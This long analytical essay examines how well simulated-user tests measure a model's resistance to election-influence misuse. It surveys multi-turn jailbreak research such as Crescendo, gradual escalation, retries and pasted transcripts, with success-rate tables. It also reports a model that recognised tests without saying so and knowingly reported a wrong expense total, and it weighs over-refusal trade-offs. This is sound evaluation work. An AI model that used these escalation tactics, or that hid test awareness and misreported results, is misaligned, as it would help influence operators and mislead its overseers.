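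The simulated users also disclosed more about their invented lives, praised the assistant more often and caused fewer misunderstandings. Each of the three general-purpose models became wordier when Liu and colleagues gave it a detailed character instead of asking it to play "a human user". This matters for Anthropic's method, which gives every simulated user a persona. But Liu and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's policy experts may well tell it to keep its messages short.

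*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also compares simulated users with people, this time in customer service. In 165 tasks, 451 people played airline and shop customers, and 31 models played the same customers. An AI agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, against 15.3% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, against 29%. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people.

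Changing a flight is easier for an agent when the simulated customer volunteers everything and never gets annoyed. The same habits could skew a test of manipulation in either direction. A talkative user gives the target more clues about the plan, which would make the target look safer than it would with a terse operator. Politeness might make a suspicious request look innocent, which would make the target look less safe.

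Zhou and colleagues found that the simulated customers also changed their approach more often, in 19.1% of GPT-4o's turns compared with 8.4% of people's, while people were more likely to complain or accuse. After a refusal, a manipulative user would do better to change the pretext than to get angry, so a simulated user may be a more skilful manipulator than an ordinary person. But the researchers detected these changes by matching phrases across whole conversations, so the figures don't show how people or models react to refusals.

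There is also little evidence on when simulated users give up. In the study by Liu and colleagues, real conversations averaged seven user turns, and four of the seven simulated users stopped sooner. The researchers had excluded short conversations from the real set, which raised its average. An operator with a client to satisfy also has different reasons for stopping than a person who wants help with a CV. The operator might stop after one refusal and switch to another company's model, or keep trying for a week.

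Neither study included anyone who wanted prohibited help. A provider that has caught real influence operations could extend the method by summarising the goal of each recorded conversation and having its simulated user pursue the same goal. It could then compare the simulated conversations with the real ones for length, disclosure and reactions to refusal. This would still miss operators the provider never caught, who may behave differently.

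Better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers and tried it on fifty tasks. Some of the model's behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They also found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. So Anthropic couldn't assume that replacing Opus 4.6 with its newest model would make the conversations more realistic.

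Dou and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants, particularly when they have varied and detailed profiles. This is compatible with the gaps that the other researchers found, because a simulated user could raise every assistant's score by ten points and still rank the assistants correctly. Such a user would be good enough for comparing two models, but not for estimating how either would do with real people. For the election suite, this suggests that comparisons between Claude models are more trustworthy than the 91% itself, provided that the simulated user's habits affect all the models about equally. To check this, Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller selection of the tasks and seeing whether the ranking stays the same.

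### When the simulated user holds back

Unlike a simulated airline customer, the simulated user in a misuse test has to plan something that developers train models not to help with, in this case an influence operation. The model playing the user may refuse, or it may make a weaker attempt by asking for less than the specification requires or giving up its objective as soon as the target model objects.

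An outright refusal by the model simulating the user is easy to find and discard, but softened requests are harder to notice because the conversation still looks complete. If the publicist in the referendum scenario never asks the target to invent residents, the target will get a good grade without being tested on that request. Its score would be too high because it would reflect the caution of both models.

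For the cyber test, Anthropic says that the attacker is a helpful-only model, which should largely prevent it from holding back. For the multi-turn tests, including the election suite, Anthropic names only Claude Opus 4.6 and doesn't say whether this is the ordinary version. It also doesn't report how often the simulated user departed from its specification, so readers can't tell whether Opus 4.6 held back or how much this affected the score.

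Models sometimes fail to stay in a role, even a harmless one. Zhou and colleagues found that some simulated customers, including UserLM, occasionally introduced themselves as the customer service agent. A developer could look for such lapses by having another grader read only the user's messages and judge whether they followed the specification. The developer could then report the target's score with and without the conversations that failed this check. If the two scores were close, softening would be a minor concern.

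### When the target recognises the test

The target model may also realise that it's being tested and behave differently than it would with a real user. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Anthropic measures it in its audits of the model's general conduct but reports no measurement for the election conversations.

In Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than earlier models did, and the company doesn't know why. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results are also in the card, tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. In one version, the model mentioned that it might be being tested in 9.8% of runs. But when the institute gave it pairs of real and test material, it identified which was which 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for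 guessing.

These results, which Anthropic reproduces in full, come from scenarios about AI research that the institute had worked to make realistic. They provide little direct evidence about election conversations. But Opus 5 could recognise far more tests when asked than it mentioned unprompted, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken awareness with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, Opus 5 noticed while checking expense claims that it had counted a receipt twice. Nothing in the task mentioned grading, but the tool produced descriptions such as "the grader likely won't care", and the model reported the wrong total without comment. In other conversations, the descriptions suggested that the model had recognised a user's attempt at manipulation without saying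 so. Most of these conversations came from the automated audit, where another model plays the user.

The company ran the tool mainly on conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the data came from an earlier version of Opus 5. The findings therefore show that unspoken awareness can occur, but not how common it is. The tool's descriptions also interpret the model's internal activity and could be wrong.

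Awareness of being tested would most likely raise a model's score, because a model that expects to be graded has a reason to be careful. But it could also lower the score. Opus 5 failed more often when a user presented a request as fiction or a mock-up, and a model that thinks the whole conversation is an exercise might likewise conclude that nobody will use the posts.

Unrealistic simulated users make it easier for the model being tested to recognize the test. A real operator may send twenty words with a spelling mistake, while a model playing the operator may send three tidy paragraphs explaining who it is and what its employer wants. A conversation that moves from a civics question to invented voters in eight neat steps could also reveal the test.

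A developer could find out how serious this is for election conversations by copying the institute's method. The developer would show the target model pairs of conversations on similar subjects, one from the test suite and one from real use, and ask which was simulated. If the model did no better than chance, recognition would be unlikely to explain much of its score. If it was right 95% of the time, the developer would still need to find out whether recognising the test changed its answers, for instance by rewriting the most obviously simulated conversations in the style of real users and comparing the failure rates.

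## How earlier turns change a model's later answers

A language model computes each reply from the text of the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. It keeps no separate record of what it has agreed to or refused. A refusal at the third turn can affect the sixth only because it is still in the text, so an attacker can benefit from rewinding the conversation to a point before the refusal, which removes it.

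The model's earlier help also stays in the text. When the user in the referendum example asks for five voices, the conversation already includes the first resident's post, which the model has just written.

There are four common explanations for how earlier turns could weaken a model's refusals. The user may give an innocent purpose early on, each request may go only slightly further than the last, the model's own replies may act as precedents, and developers may have trained the model to refuse using mostly short exchanges. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others. A long conversation can also make refusal easier by revealing the user's intent.

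### An innocent purpose

If a user says that some posts are for a class or a novel, the model can interpret later requests as harmless. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such explanations change a model's answers, though they were interested in honest users. They started from 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and explains, after an unhelpful reply, that this is for a marketing course.

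The researchers ran 5,970 simulated conversations with 14 models. In some, the user explained the purpose at least once. In others, the user only objected, rephrased the request or said things like "I see". Another model scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful, and each conversation got the score of its worst reply. These are the averages for five of the models:

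| Model | First reply | Purpose given in the first message | Conversation without an explanation | Conversation with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because their conversations had the same range of lengths, which gave the models similar numbers of chances to slip. All 14 models scored 0.4 to 1.3 points higher when the user gave an innocent purpose, which is good experimental evidence that such a purpose makes models less guarded.

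No model's average reached 4, and much of the extra help was what an honest user should get. The models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed before any explanation, and between 37.0% and 75.2% in conversations that included one. But a model can't check whether the user is really taking a marketing course, and someone planning to impersonate a politician can make the same claim.

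A cautious first reply did little to keep later replies cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B both started at 1.5, but their conversations with an explanation ended at 2.1 and 3.9, respectively. Zheng and colleagues found that models that refused firmly at the start had no lasting safety advantage.

### Small steps

Gradual escalation assumes that a request looks less alarming when it goes only a little further than the one before. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft looked for signs of this inside two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). They studied Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers until it gets something the model would normally refuse.

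The team first trained a classifier on ordinary single exchanges to tell harmful answers from harmless ones by the model's internal activity. Then they took the final, harmful answer from each of five conversations in which Crescendo had succeeded and fed it back through the model, unchanged, with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. With more history attached, the classifier tended to mark less of the answer as harmful, and adding just one earlier exchange usually caused a sharp drop.

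This fits the idea that small steps matter but doesn't establish it, because all five conversations were gradual and larger steps might have had the same effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier may have been responding to something other than harmfulness. To isolate the effect of step size, researchers would need to compare conversations that have the same opening, final request and number of turns but differ in how gradually they approach that request.

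Limited evidence suggests that a harmless opening makes little difference when the conversation then jumps straight to an openly harmful request. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for steering models towards constructive refusals, includes a test that places one harmless question and its answer before an openly harmful request on a related topic. An internal signal connected with refusal was active for 93.0% of the harmful requests on their own and for 89.5% after the harmless exchange. However, the test used only one earlier exchange, and it measured an internal signal, not whether the model refused.

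### The model's own replies

A model can go wrong in a conversation even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models 600 ordinary tasks, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. In one version, the model got the full instructions in a single message. In another, a simulated user revealed them one piece at a time.

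Across more than 200,000 conversations, models performed 39% worse on average when they got the instructions one piece at a time. Models that got all the pieces as a list in one message did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. The models could still do the tasks in their better runs, but the gap between their better and worse runs more than doubled. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instructions into two pieces hurt performance about as much as splitting them into eight.

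Laban and Hayashi blame this partly on models answering too soon and then relying on those answers. One of their follow-up tests supports this. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 when they came in pieces. When the user repeated every piece in a final message, the score rose only to 76.6, so the earlier conversation still lowered the score even when the model had all the information in one place.

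Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the decline occurs because models misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lose the ability to do the task. If this is right, influence operations should be especially hard for a model to recognise, because the operator deliberately conceals their purpose.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how a model's own earlier replies affect its later ones. The researchers tested five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the same kinds of task, and all five still did worse when the instructions came in pieces. The researchers then took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" while keeping the user's messages, and had the model write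 its last reply again.

The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, because large changes in both directions partly offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, removing the earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. To check that the shorter text wasn't responsible, the researchers repeated the replacement word until it was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations where they tried this, the gain was almost the same (0.068 against 0.069).

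A model's earlier replies therefore affect its later ones, sometimes for the better. None of these tasks involved a request the model should refuse, so they don't show that helping once makes a model more likely to help with something worse. The only evidence on that comes from the small Microsoft study. When Bullwinkel and colleagues prevented the model's earlier replies from influencing how it processed the harmful answer, the classifier marked more of the answer as harmful in some conversations, but the result changed much less in others.

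They also pasted each conversation into one long user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The internal activity was nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. In these five conversations, the effect depended on what the earlier text contained and hardly at all on who had written it. This counts against the idea that the model keeps agreeing in order to seem consistent, as people may do.

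### Training on short exchanges

If developers train a model to refuse using mostly single-message examples, it may not learn to refuse when the harm is spread across a conversation. One of the two models in the Microsoft study had extra training, called circuit breakers, meant to disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. The inventors of circuit breakers had reported that various single-message attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks for ten harmful goals, which succeeded 54.2% of the time against the protected model and 64.2% against the ordinary one.

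The 3.8% and 54.2% figures come from different attacks, and the Crescendo attacker had up to ten turns and could go back and try again up to ten times. The researchers also found that the automated scorer's judgments of success didn't always match their own. Even so, the protection did little against Crescendo, so it evidently didn't carry over well from single messages to conversations.

Another test is to add conversations to the safety training, as *X-Boundary* (2025) did while developing a defence against multi-turn attacks. The added conversations made attacks less successful but increased over-refusal. Adding more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones reduced over-refusal but made multi-turn attacks much more successful.

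*TRACE* (2026) shows how steep this trade-off can be. It describes a training method for multi-turn safety, with a setting for how strongly to penalise harmful behaviour. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The safe prompts come from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Model or setting | Average success of multi-turn attacks | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
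| Llama 3.1 8B before the training | not given in this comparison | 5.48% |
| W-DOOR, a rival method | 59.28% | 11.75% |
| TRACE, weakest setting | 31.32% | 12.15% |
| TRACE, strongest setting | 23.63% | 47.52% |

Models trained with TRACE let through roughly half as many attacks as those trained with W-DOOR while refusing safe prompts at about the same rate, so better training can reduce the problem without simply making the model refuse more. But going from the weakest setting to the strongest cut attack success by less than eight percentage points, and at the strongest setting the model refused nearly half of the safe prompts.

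These results show that training affects how well a model resists harmful requests over a conversation. They don't prove that short training exchanges caused the weakness, since extra safety training of another kind might also have helped. XSTest uses only single prompts, so it can't show whether the training made the model refuse a campaign volunteer halfway through a long, legitimate conversation.

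### Changes in a model's stated position

Conversation can also change a model's position on whether a request is acceptable. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after ten rounds of discussion with another model. The questions included thirty moral dilemmas and thirty safety queries (requests a model might refuse). In some discussions the models debated, and in others one tried to persuade the other with a particular technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy.

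GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% after persuasion with facts. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 24.9% and 27.2%. The researchers also measured changes in what the models chose to do, such as which tool they picked for a task. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its choices in 40.6% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0%. When the researchers varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds, most of the change in stated positions came early, while the change in actions kept growing. Actions matter more for misuse, because an operator needs the model to write posts, whatever opinion it states.

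These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't measure how often conversation leads a model to drop a refusal. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety queries and argued that they were harmful, which could persuade the other model to refuse too. They had also chosen safety queries on which one model complied and the other refused, so the models always started out disagreeing. A random set of requests would probably have produced fewer changes.

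Models also changed their positions without anyone arguing with them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers on 27.2% of survey questions about subjects such as gun control, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The models' stated positions tended to move towards the political side the text favoured, whichever side that was. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the effect, which suggests that the general slant of the material mattered. An operator might cause a similar shift by pasting in a client's briefing documents before asking for anything, but the study didn't test requests for propaganda.

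### When the history reveals the plan

The conversation history can also contain evidence against the user. For example, a user might invent people and then ask for a schedule for their posts. A model given only the latest message can't connect the schedule to the invented people.

Anthropic saw Claude Opus 5 become more cautious in this way, though in conversations about child safety. When a user asked for research on child grooming tactics, the model assumed good intentions and described the tactics in detail, presenting the information as useful for prevention. It refused in later turns as the user's bad intent became more apparent. Anthropic thought the model should have given less detail while the user's purpose was still unclear.

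In this case, the earlier turns did make it easier for the model to refuse, but only after it had supplied the information. Signs of bad intent may also be clearer in that subject than in politics, because wanting to get closer to a particular child reveals a dangerous purpose in a way that wanting to win a referendum does not.

In an example closer to influence operations, from Anthropic's election tests, a user asked for tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people. Opus 5 declined and explained that the tweets could serve as templates for astroturfing. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 was more consistent than Opus 4.8 at recognising when a harmless-looking part of a request could serve a harmful purpose.

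The company doesn't say whether this exchange came from a multi-turn conversation or from one of its single prompts with an ambiguous purpose. In a conversation, earlier messages might have revealed the user's intent. If it was a single prompt, the model inferred the risk from the request alone, and the example isn't evidence of how earlier turns affect later answers. The refusal may also have been a mistake, since a satirist or a teacher could want the same tweets.

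Models' internal activity suggests that earlier turns carry useful information about harm. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used three types of multi-turn attack on three small open models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They compared the models' internal activity during these attacks with their activity during harmless conversations on matching topics. The two patterns of activity became easier to tell apart as the conversations went on, and were generally harder to tell apart when the researchers kept only the latest message.

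In the Microsoft study, by contrast, more history made a harmful answer look more innocent, but the two teams measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined how the model processed its own final answer, using a classifier trained on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez examined how the model processed the user's latest message, and they got their clearest results when they learned the difference from whole conversations. Both findings could be true if signs of harm build up over a conversation in a form that tools designed for single messages don't detect.

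These signs don't necessarily lead to a refusal. In the three small models, the activity that distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones was only weakly related to the activity that distinguished failed attacks from successful ones. The researchers used the latter as a rough stand-in for refusal. A model may therefore help even when its internal activity distinguishes the conversation from a harmless one. The study didn't test whether strengthening this link would prevent attacks, and larger models may work differently.

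### Which effect is stronger

Longer conversations can produce both more refusals and more failures. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for safety testing, let simulated users continue for up to five, six or seven turns. As the limit rose from five to seven, the overall failure rate rose from 5.7% to 7.9%. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 13.8% to 19.7%, and the Llama 2 and Phi-3 families also refused more often. The Phi-3 models refused early in conversations but complied later.

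Other tests with a hostile user also show more failures as the conversation continues. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), 25.9% of conversations that opened with a human-written message had produced unsafe text after one turn, and 44.7% had after five. More turns also give the user more attempts, so the conversation history doesn't explain the whole increase.

Length alone doesn't seem to weaken refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often eight models refused harmful tasks in a single exchange with how often they ended in refusal over several turns. Four models refused more often over several turns and four refused less often, with an average difference of about six percentage points. The two tests weren't designed to match, so the comparison is rough.

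A model is probably more likely to give harmful help when a user deliberately steers the conversation toward it. The size of the effect depends on how the developer trained the model, what the user reveals along the way and whether the final request is obviously harmful. The last two factors favor influence operators, who can hide their plans and mostly need help that looks like ordinary campaign work.

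## Whether gradual steps matter or only the number of attempts

If models fail more often in conversations only because they have more chances to make a mistake, the gradual steps contribute nothing, and an operator could do just as well by sending the same direct request repeatedly. A provider would then need to look for accounts that keep retrying. If the order of the requests also matters, the provider would also need to track how each conversation develops.

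### What chance alone would produce

Suppose the model has the same probability h of giving an unacceptable reply on every turn, whatever came before. Then the probability that a conversation of T turns contains no unacceptable replies is (1 − h)ᵀ.

Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful election prompts, but h could still be above zero, because a model that occasionally fails can decline 300 prompts in a row by luck. If h were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. As in the earlier example, 90.4% of ten-turn conversations would stay clean at that rate, close to the 91% that Opus 5 scored.

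Ten turns is only a guess, and the table shows how much it matters for Opus 5.

| Turns per conversation | Failure rate per turn that would give a score of 91% | Chance of no failures in 300 single prompts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 24% |

Chance is a reasonable explanation if the conversations lasted twenty turns, but a poor one if they lasted about five. Anthropic may also have run more than 300 harmful trials. Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the 300 legitimate prompts on the API, which is half a prompt, so Anthropic must have run those prompts more than once. If it also ran each harmful prompt twice, and each repeat counts as a new trial, the upper limit for h falls to 0.5%. About 95% of ten-turn conversations would then stay clean.

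The formula also assumes that every turn is as hard for the model to judge as a single prompt. In a gradual conversation, the opening questions are usually harmless, so the model has little chance of failing on them, while a later request may be harder to judge than an open request for help with a fake campaign.

The turns are also unlikely to be independent, since some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose the model fails on 10% of turns in one conversation out of ten and never fails in the rest. Its average failure rate is still 1%, but because the failures are concentrated in a few conversations, 93.5% of ten-turn conversations contain no failures, compared with 90.4% if each turn independently had a 1% chance of failure.

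With so many assumptions, the calculation can't show that chance is the right explanation, only that the published scores don't rule it out.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss when researchers can meaningfully compare attack success rates. They imagine a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The new treatment could look better just because its patients had less time to die. Similarly, a model can look safer in a single-prompt test than in a conversation just because it had fewer chances to comply.

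*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time over five turns. It attributes the improvement to the attacker's step-by-step adaptation and a gradual weakening of the model's defences. But repeated attempts alone could explain the improvement, since five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

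### Retrying compared with gradual steps

The survey by Li and colleagues that describes multi-turn attacks as a loop also includes experiments on this question. In one, the researchers tested three ways of pursuing 100 harmful goals with four models. They asked directly once, retried up to ten times in the same conversation with small changes of wording, or began with safe, related topics and moved gradually to more sensitive ones over up to ten turns. The gradual method was foot-in-the-door, this time in a real conversation. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success.

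| Target model | Asked once | Retried in one conversation | Gradual steps | Ten independent attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Retrying added 2 to 6 percentage points, while gradual steps added 39 to 62. Both methods allowed ten turns, so the length of the conversation can't explain the difference.

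The calculated column shows what would have happened if every attempt had the same chance of success as the first. Real retries did far worse. One likely reason is that the model refuses some goals every time and helps with others every time. Retrying helps only with prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Chouldechova and colleagues found signs of such differences between prompts in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. Making a model's answers more random greatly changed how success was spread across the prompts, but it hardly changed the average success rate of a single attempt, except at the highest randomness settings.

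Asking repeatedly may also have worked less well because each refusal stayed in the conversation. The researchers didn't try starting a new conversation for each attempt, so the experiment shows that gradual steps work much better than asking repeatedly in the same conversation, but not that they work better than asking in a new one each time.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the order of the steps matters. Before each of 50 harmful final questions, the attacker asked preliminary questions labeled by how malicious they were. The researchers arranged these from least to most malicious, repeated mild ones, or put them in random order, keeping the number of turns the same.

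| Target model | Rising order | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Rising order came first or tied for first on every model. It succeeded on 18 more of the 50 final questions than repeating mild questions did with Llama 3, and on 12 more with Gemma 2, but on at most five more with any other model. A better order can't help much when a model already gives way in nearly every conversation, as both Vicuna models did with mild questions.

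In another experiment, the researchers fixed the number of steps and the final level of malice and varied only how quickly the questions escalated. The success rate against Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 96% across seven schedules. Some of this variation may be noise, because questions that escalated evenly succeeded 82% of the time in the earlier experiment and 68% in this one. But noise is unlikely to explain a 76-point range, and the number of steps cannot explain it because it was fixed.

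The attacker's ability to adapt also seems to matter. With the number of turns and retries fixed, an attacker that chose its approach after reading the whole conversation succeeded 20 to 28 percentage points more often than one that followed a single plan. The adaptive attacker also had several plans to choose from, which may explain part of the difference.

Li and colleagues conclude that arranging a harmful goal across turns appears to have an effect beyond that of the conversation's length. The evidence supports this for the models they tested, but the experiments on retrying and order used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

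### A persistent user without a plan

Other evidence suggests that persistence can work even without gradual steps. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a simulated user keep pursuing one harmful goal, without telling it to escalate. The goal was to get either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. They tested three open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, with a second copy of each model playing the user. Llama Guard 4, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, judged every answer.

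Depending on the model and the goal, 85% to 100% of first answers were safe, but only 38% to 61% of sixth answers were. In longer conversations, the share of safe answers fell to between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first. If every turn were independent and equally hard, more attempts would give a model more chances to fail, but the share of safe answers at each turn would stay level. The steep fall rules out this simple version of the chance explanation for these models.

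The decline doesn't prove that the models' resistance weakened, however. The figures include conversations in which the model had already given an unsafe answer, and a model that has started helping may keep helping. This could explain the whole decline for Gemma on medical advice, where 85% of first answers were safe. If 15% of the remaining safe conversations turned unsafe at each answer and stayed unsafe, 38% would still be safe at the sixth, the figure Salmani and Lewis reported.

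The same explanation fails for four of the six combinations of model and goal. In each, all 20 first answers were safe, but between 39% and 57% of the sixth answers were unsafe. If the risk had been constant and high enough to produce this decline in safe answers, at least some of the 80 first answers would almost certainly have been unsafe. Either how the model responded to the growing history or how the user asked must have changed during the conversation.

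This looks inconsistent with the small benefit from retrying in the survey, but the two persistent users behaved differently. The survey's user made only small changes to its wording. The user in this study could write any message that pursued the goal, so it may have drifted into gradual steps without a plan. The measures also differed, because Llama Guard marked any unsafe answer, while the survey's grader checked whether the attacker had achieved a particular goal. This study tested only two goals, so it can't show how common the decline is.

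A better measure would take only the conversations in which the model has not yet failed and record how many fail at each turn. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) does this for factual questions. It starts with correct answers and records which of up to eight follow-ups first leads the model to give an inconsistent answer. In misuse tests, this method would show whether the risk of a first failure rises during a conversation. A rise could still come from harder requests in later turns, so researchers would also need to make the same requests in new conversations and compare the results.

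### How much depends on the attacker's budget

Some attacks use a conversation mainly as a way to try many things. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests under two budgets. The generous one followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited one allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

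| Attack | Generous budget | Limited budget | Limited budget, with three judges agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

The success rates of Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming fell by 20 to 35 percentage points under the limited budget. All three can abandon an unsuccessful approach and try another, and much of their success therefore came from the number of attempts. Crescendo and foot-in-the-door, which rely on gradual escalation, lost little or nothing.

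Each attack used its own judge in the first two columns, but in the last column three judge models had to agree that an attack had succeeded. Under that rule, foot-in-the-door fell from near the top of the table to the bottom. On GPT-4o with the generous budget, its success rate dropped from 86.8% to 17.6%.

This affects the survey's experiment on retrying, whose gradual condition used the same method. Li and colleagues' comparison may well hold, because they used one judge for all three conditions, and it wasn't the lenient judge from *MT-JailBench*. But a judge could be more likely to mistake a harmless answer for a success after a gradual conversation than after a direct request, so the true advantage of gradual steps could be smaller than the survey suggests.

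Gradual attacks can also benefit from more attempts. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly ran an attack that wrote its messages the way Crescendo does, success was high within the first few runs and eventually about equal to that of an attack that used a new strategy each time. They found that, under a fixed budget, success varied more with how an attack wrote its messages than with its rules for retrying and restarting. The benchmark has no single-prompt condition, so it can't show how well ten direct requests would have done.

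### Conversations pasted into one message

Pasting a conversation into one message gives the model only one chance to fail, because it replies only once. *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reported that this worked well when the message included the model's answers, but early trials with the questions alone failed. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) likewise found that a single prompt imitating a conversation worked better than one without the model's replies.

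*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that single prompts made from human attack conversations often matched the original conversations or beat them by up to 17.5 percentage points. But one of its scores took the best result from three versions of each prompt, which gave the single prompts an advantage.

These results suggest that the accumulated text can weaken a refusal even when the model has only one chance to fail. This agrees with the small Microsoft study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which pasted attacks generally still worked. But Ha and colleagues used only conversations in which human red-teamers had already succeeded. Those successes may have depended partly on luck or on earlier failed attempts, so the attacker may have used more than one attempt even if the final test contains a single message.

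Together, the studies suggest that gradual steps and the number of attempts both matter. A well-arranged conversation is more likely to succeed, and starting again gives the attacker more chances. How much each matters depends on the model and on how consistently it refuses the direct request.

Requests for help with influence operations may differ from the general harmful requests in these studies. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon will probably refuse on later attempts too. A request for posts written as if by several residents is more ambiguous, so the model's answer may vary more between attempts. New attempts would then be more likely to work, and an operator would have less need for gradual steps. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia found that misleading single messages did slightly better than gradual conversations, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish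 it.

### A test that would separate the explanations

To find out for influence operations, a developer could pursue the same goals in several ways. In the referendum example, the goal might be a set of posts by five invented residents, with a schedule that hides their common source. With a budget of ten replies, the conditions would be:

| Condition | What the target model receives | Replies used |
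|---|---|---|
| One direct request | The whole goal in one message | 1 |
| Ten direct requests | The whole goal in ten new conversations, with different wording each time | 10 |
| Retries in one conversation | The whole goal, with new wording after each refusal | Up to 10 |
| Gradual steps | A ten-turn conversation that moves towards the goal | Up to 10 |
| Pasted transcript | The first nine turns of a gradual conversation and the final request, all in one message | 9 to produce the transcript and 1 to answer |

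*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a similar budget to compare attacks. Conversations last at most five turns, and one of the single-prompt attackers can send up to five versions of its request. The target answers each version without seeing the earlier ones.

The same model should write the user's messages in every condition. The direct requests should use the same pretexts as the gradual ones, because otherwise the test would compare an honest request for a fake campaign with a disguised one. The transcripts should come from all the gradual conversations, including those that failed, to avoid selecting only those that succeeded by chance.

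One grader should judge everything the user has obtained by the end, without knowing which condition produced it. In a gradual conversation, the posts, characters and schedule may arrive in different replies, so judging only the last reply would miss most of the help.

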